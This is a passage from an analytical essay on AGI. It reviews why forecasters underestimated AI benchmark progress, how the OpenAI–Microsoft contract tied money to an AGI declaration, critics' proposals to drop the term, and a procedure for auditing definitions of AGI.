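Todd attributes part of his error to how he read the numbers. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in six months. If it keeps gaining two points every six months, it will reach 12% after another two years. If it keeps doubling, it will reach 64%. Todd now thinks that early gains should usually be read as doubling, although no score can go on doubling for long. He had also been unsure whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, and had assumed a pace between that and the earlier, slower one.

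A third reason comes closer to the error of expecting too little of AI because it lacks something. Todd gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics by December 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. He treated insight as an additional ability, somewhat as others treat will or wisdom. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted in July 2025 that AI would make such progress, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

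The scores don't measure how common this reasoning was, because a forecaster who writes down 32% doesn't record whether she was thinking of trend lines or the nature of the mind. Todd's findings are good evidence that people expected too little of AI, but weak evidence that they did so because they believed machines lack will or wisdom.

His results also give a reason to avoid the first error. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Someone who had seen the FrontierMath results in advance and inferred that AI would soon do everyone's job would have been wrong about 2026. Hanania writes in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that those who predicted rapid improvement have clearly been correct, and that this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling.

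The missing disruption may mean that models lack abilities that jobs require but benchmarks don't test, or only that companies take years to reorganise. Revenue rose faster than almost anyone predicted, so many customers evidently find the models useful already. The evidence of the last 18 months therefore counts against low expectations of AI's skill, but it doesn't yet show how much of a job that skill covers.

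### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, a lot of money depended on what counted as AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence that covered only its pre-AGI technology. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

In late 2024 the press reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed the year before to define AGI as a system capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. This definition was easier to argue about in court than "highly autonomous systems", but it has little to do with intelligence. A system that cured malaria would fail the test if OpenAI planned to give the cure away, while a moderately intelligent system for placing advertisements might pass.

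The companies changed the terms in October 2025. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032, even for models built after AGI. Some other terms, including OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments, still depended on AGI. If OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to confirm it. The panel would have had to choose among the conflicting definitions in the table above, and billions of dollars would have depended on its choice.

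By September 2026, declaring AGI no longer had contractual consequences for OpenAI. When a reporter at the Astra briefing asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman made this point and called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term and that OpenAI now loses nothing by using it. Brockman may have been sincere, but outsiders can learn less from a declaration now that it would no longer set off a dispute with OpenAI's largest investor.

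### The case for dropping the term

Some critics want researchers to stop aiming at AGI. In a 2025 position paper, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argued that the term creates an illusion of agreement among people with different goals. They also argued that it encourages bad science, because nobody can properly test a claim about something so vague, and that it makes political choices about what AI should be for look like technical ones. They wanted researchers to name specific goals and to include more people in choosing them.

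The same year, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the more practical objection that AGI is not a milestone, because no single level of capability would bring sudden economic effects. New technology takes a long time to spread through an economy, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI wouldn't help a business or a government decide what to do next. The months since Astra's release fit this argument fairly well, since people argued about the announcement for weeks but nobody's plans seem to have depended on who was right.

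Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, an excerpt from a 2026 book, proposes replacing the term "AGI" with "Obsoleting Machine". It argues that "AGI" emphasises thinking like a human, when the important question is whether a machine can produce labour. An Obsoleting Machine could join a team indefinitely and do a whole job. The excerpt compares today's models to a consultant whom a company can hire only once. Each new consultant can read the previous one's notes, but does a limited amount of work and then leaves.

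This term is easier to apply than "AGI", and Astra clearly doesn't meet its standard. But the term still has some of the ambiguity of "AGI". The author points out that a company could automate 99.9% of a process and still need a person for the rest. Judgement may matter most in that remaining part.

Defenders of the term AGI can reply that even a vague goal gives research a direction. In the 1990s, when talk of thinking machines could ruin a researcher's reputation, the idea of AGI gave a small group something to work towards. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", so he never needed to define exactly when the goal would be reached.

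The reply works as long as the same work counts as progress under every definition. That was true when machines could do almost nothing, because better memory, faster learning and more autonomy were all progress. The definitions now lead to different work, so "towards AGI" is no longer a useful instruction for the people who hold them. A laboratory guided by Hendrycks and colleagues would work on long-term memory, and one guided by OpenAI's charter would build agents that need less supervision. One guided by Bengio would try to make a highly capable system with no goals, and Aguirre thinks nobody should build full AGI at all.

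### A procedure for judging claims

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* takes a position between keeping the word as it is and giving it up. Its author, J. E. Aguilera Briones, argues that more evidence about machines won't end the dispute, because the definitions measure different things. He writes that three leading proposals are "not three estimates of one quantity". He also thinks that calling something intelligent partly expresses approval, and that people will go on disagreeing about what deserves that approval.

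He therefore offers a procedure for governments and other institutions that have to decide whether to rely on someone else's definition. They first score its fitness as a public standard on five criteria, which should bring out hidden assumptions. For example, "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions. A separate audit covers who wrote the definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may change it later.

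Aguilera Briones tested the procedure on the claim that current models are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to compare six kinds of position.

| Kind of position | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Could be certified |
| Levels of capability | Not certified |
| Human mental abilities | Not certified |
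| Efficient learning | Not certified |
| Economic value | Undecided without evidence that AI replaces labour |
| AGI is not a meaningful threshold | Declines to answer |

The result for efficient learning relied on tests from before ARC-AGI-3, so it needs rechecking. The paper also acknowledges that one person chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration, and nobody knows yet whether a second judge would reach the same verdicts.

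The audit is the more useful half because it works even where the scores can be disputed. In Brockman's case, OpenAI built the model, profits from the claim and published most of the scores. Brockman gave no fixed definition that anyone could hold him to later, and left the verdict to the company's customers. Marcus and Brundage did much better on the same points. They expected opposite results, wrote their criteria three years before the deadline, and neither will be the judge.
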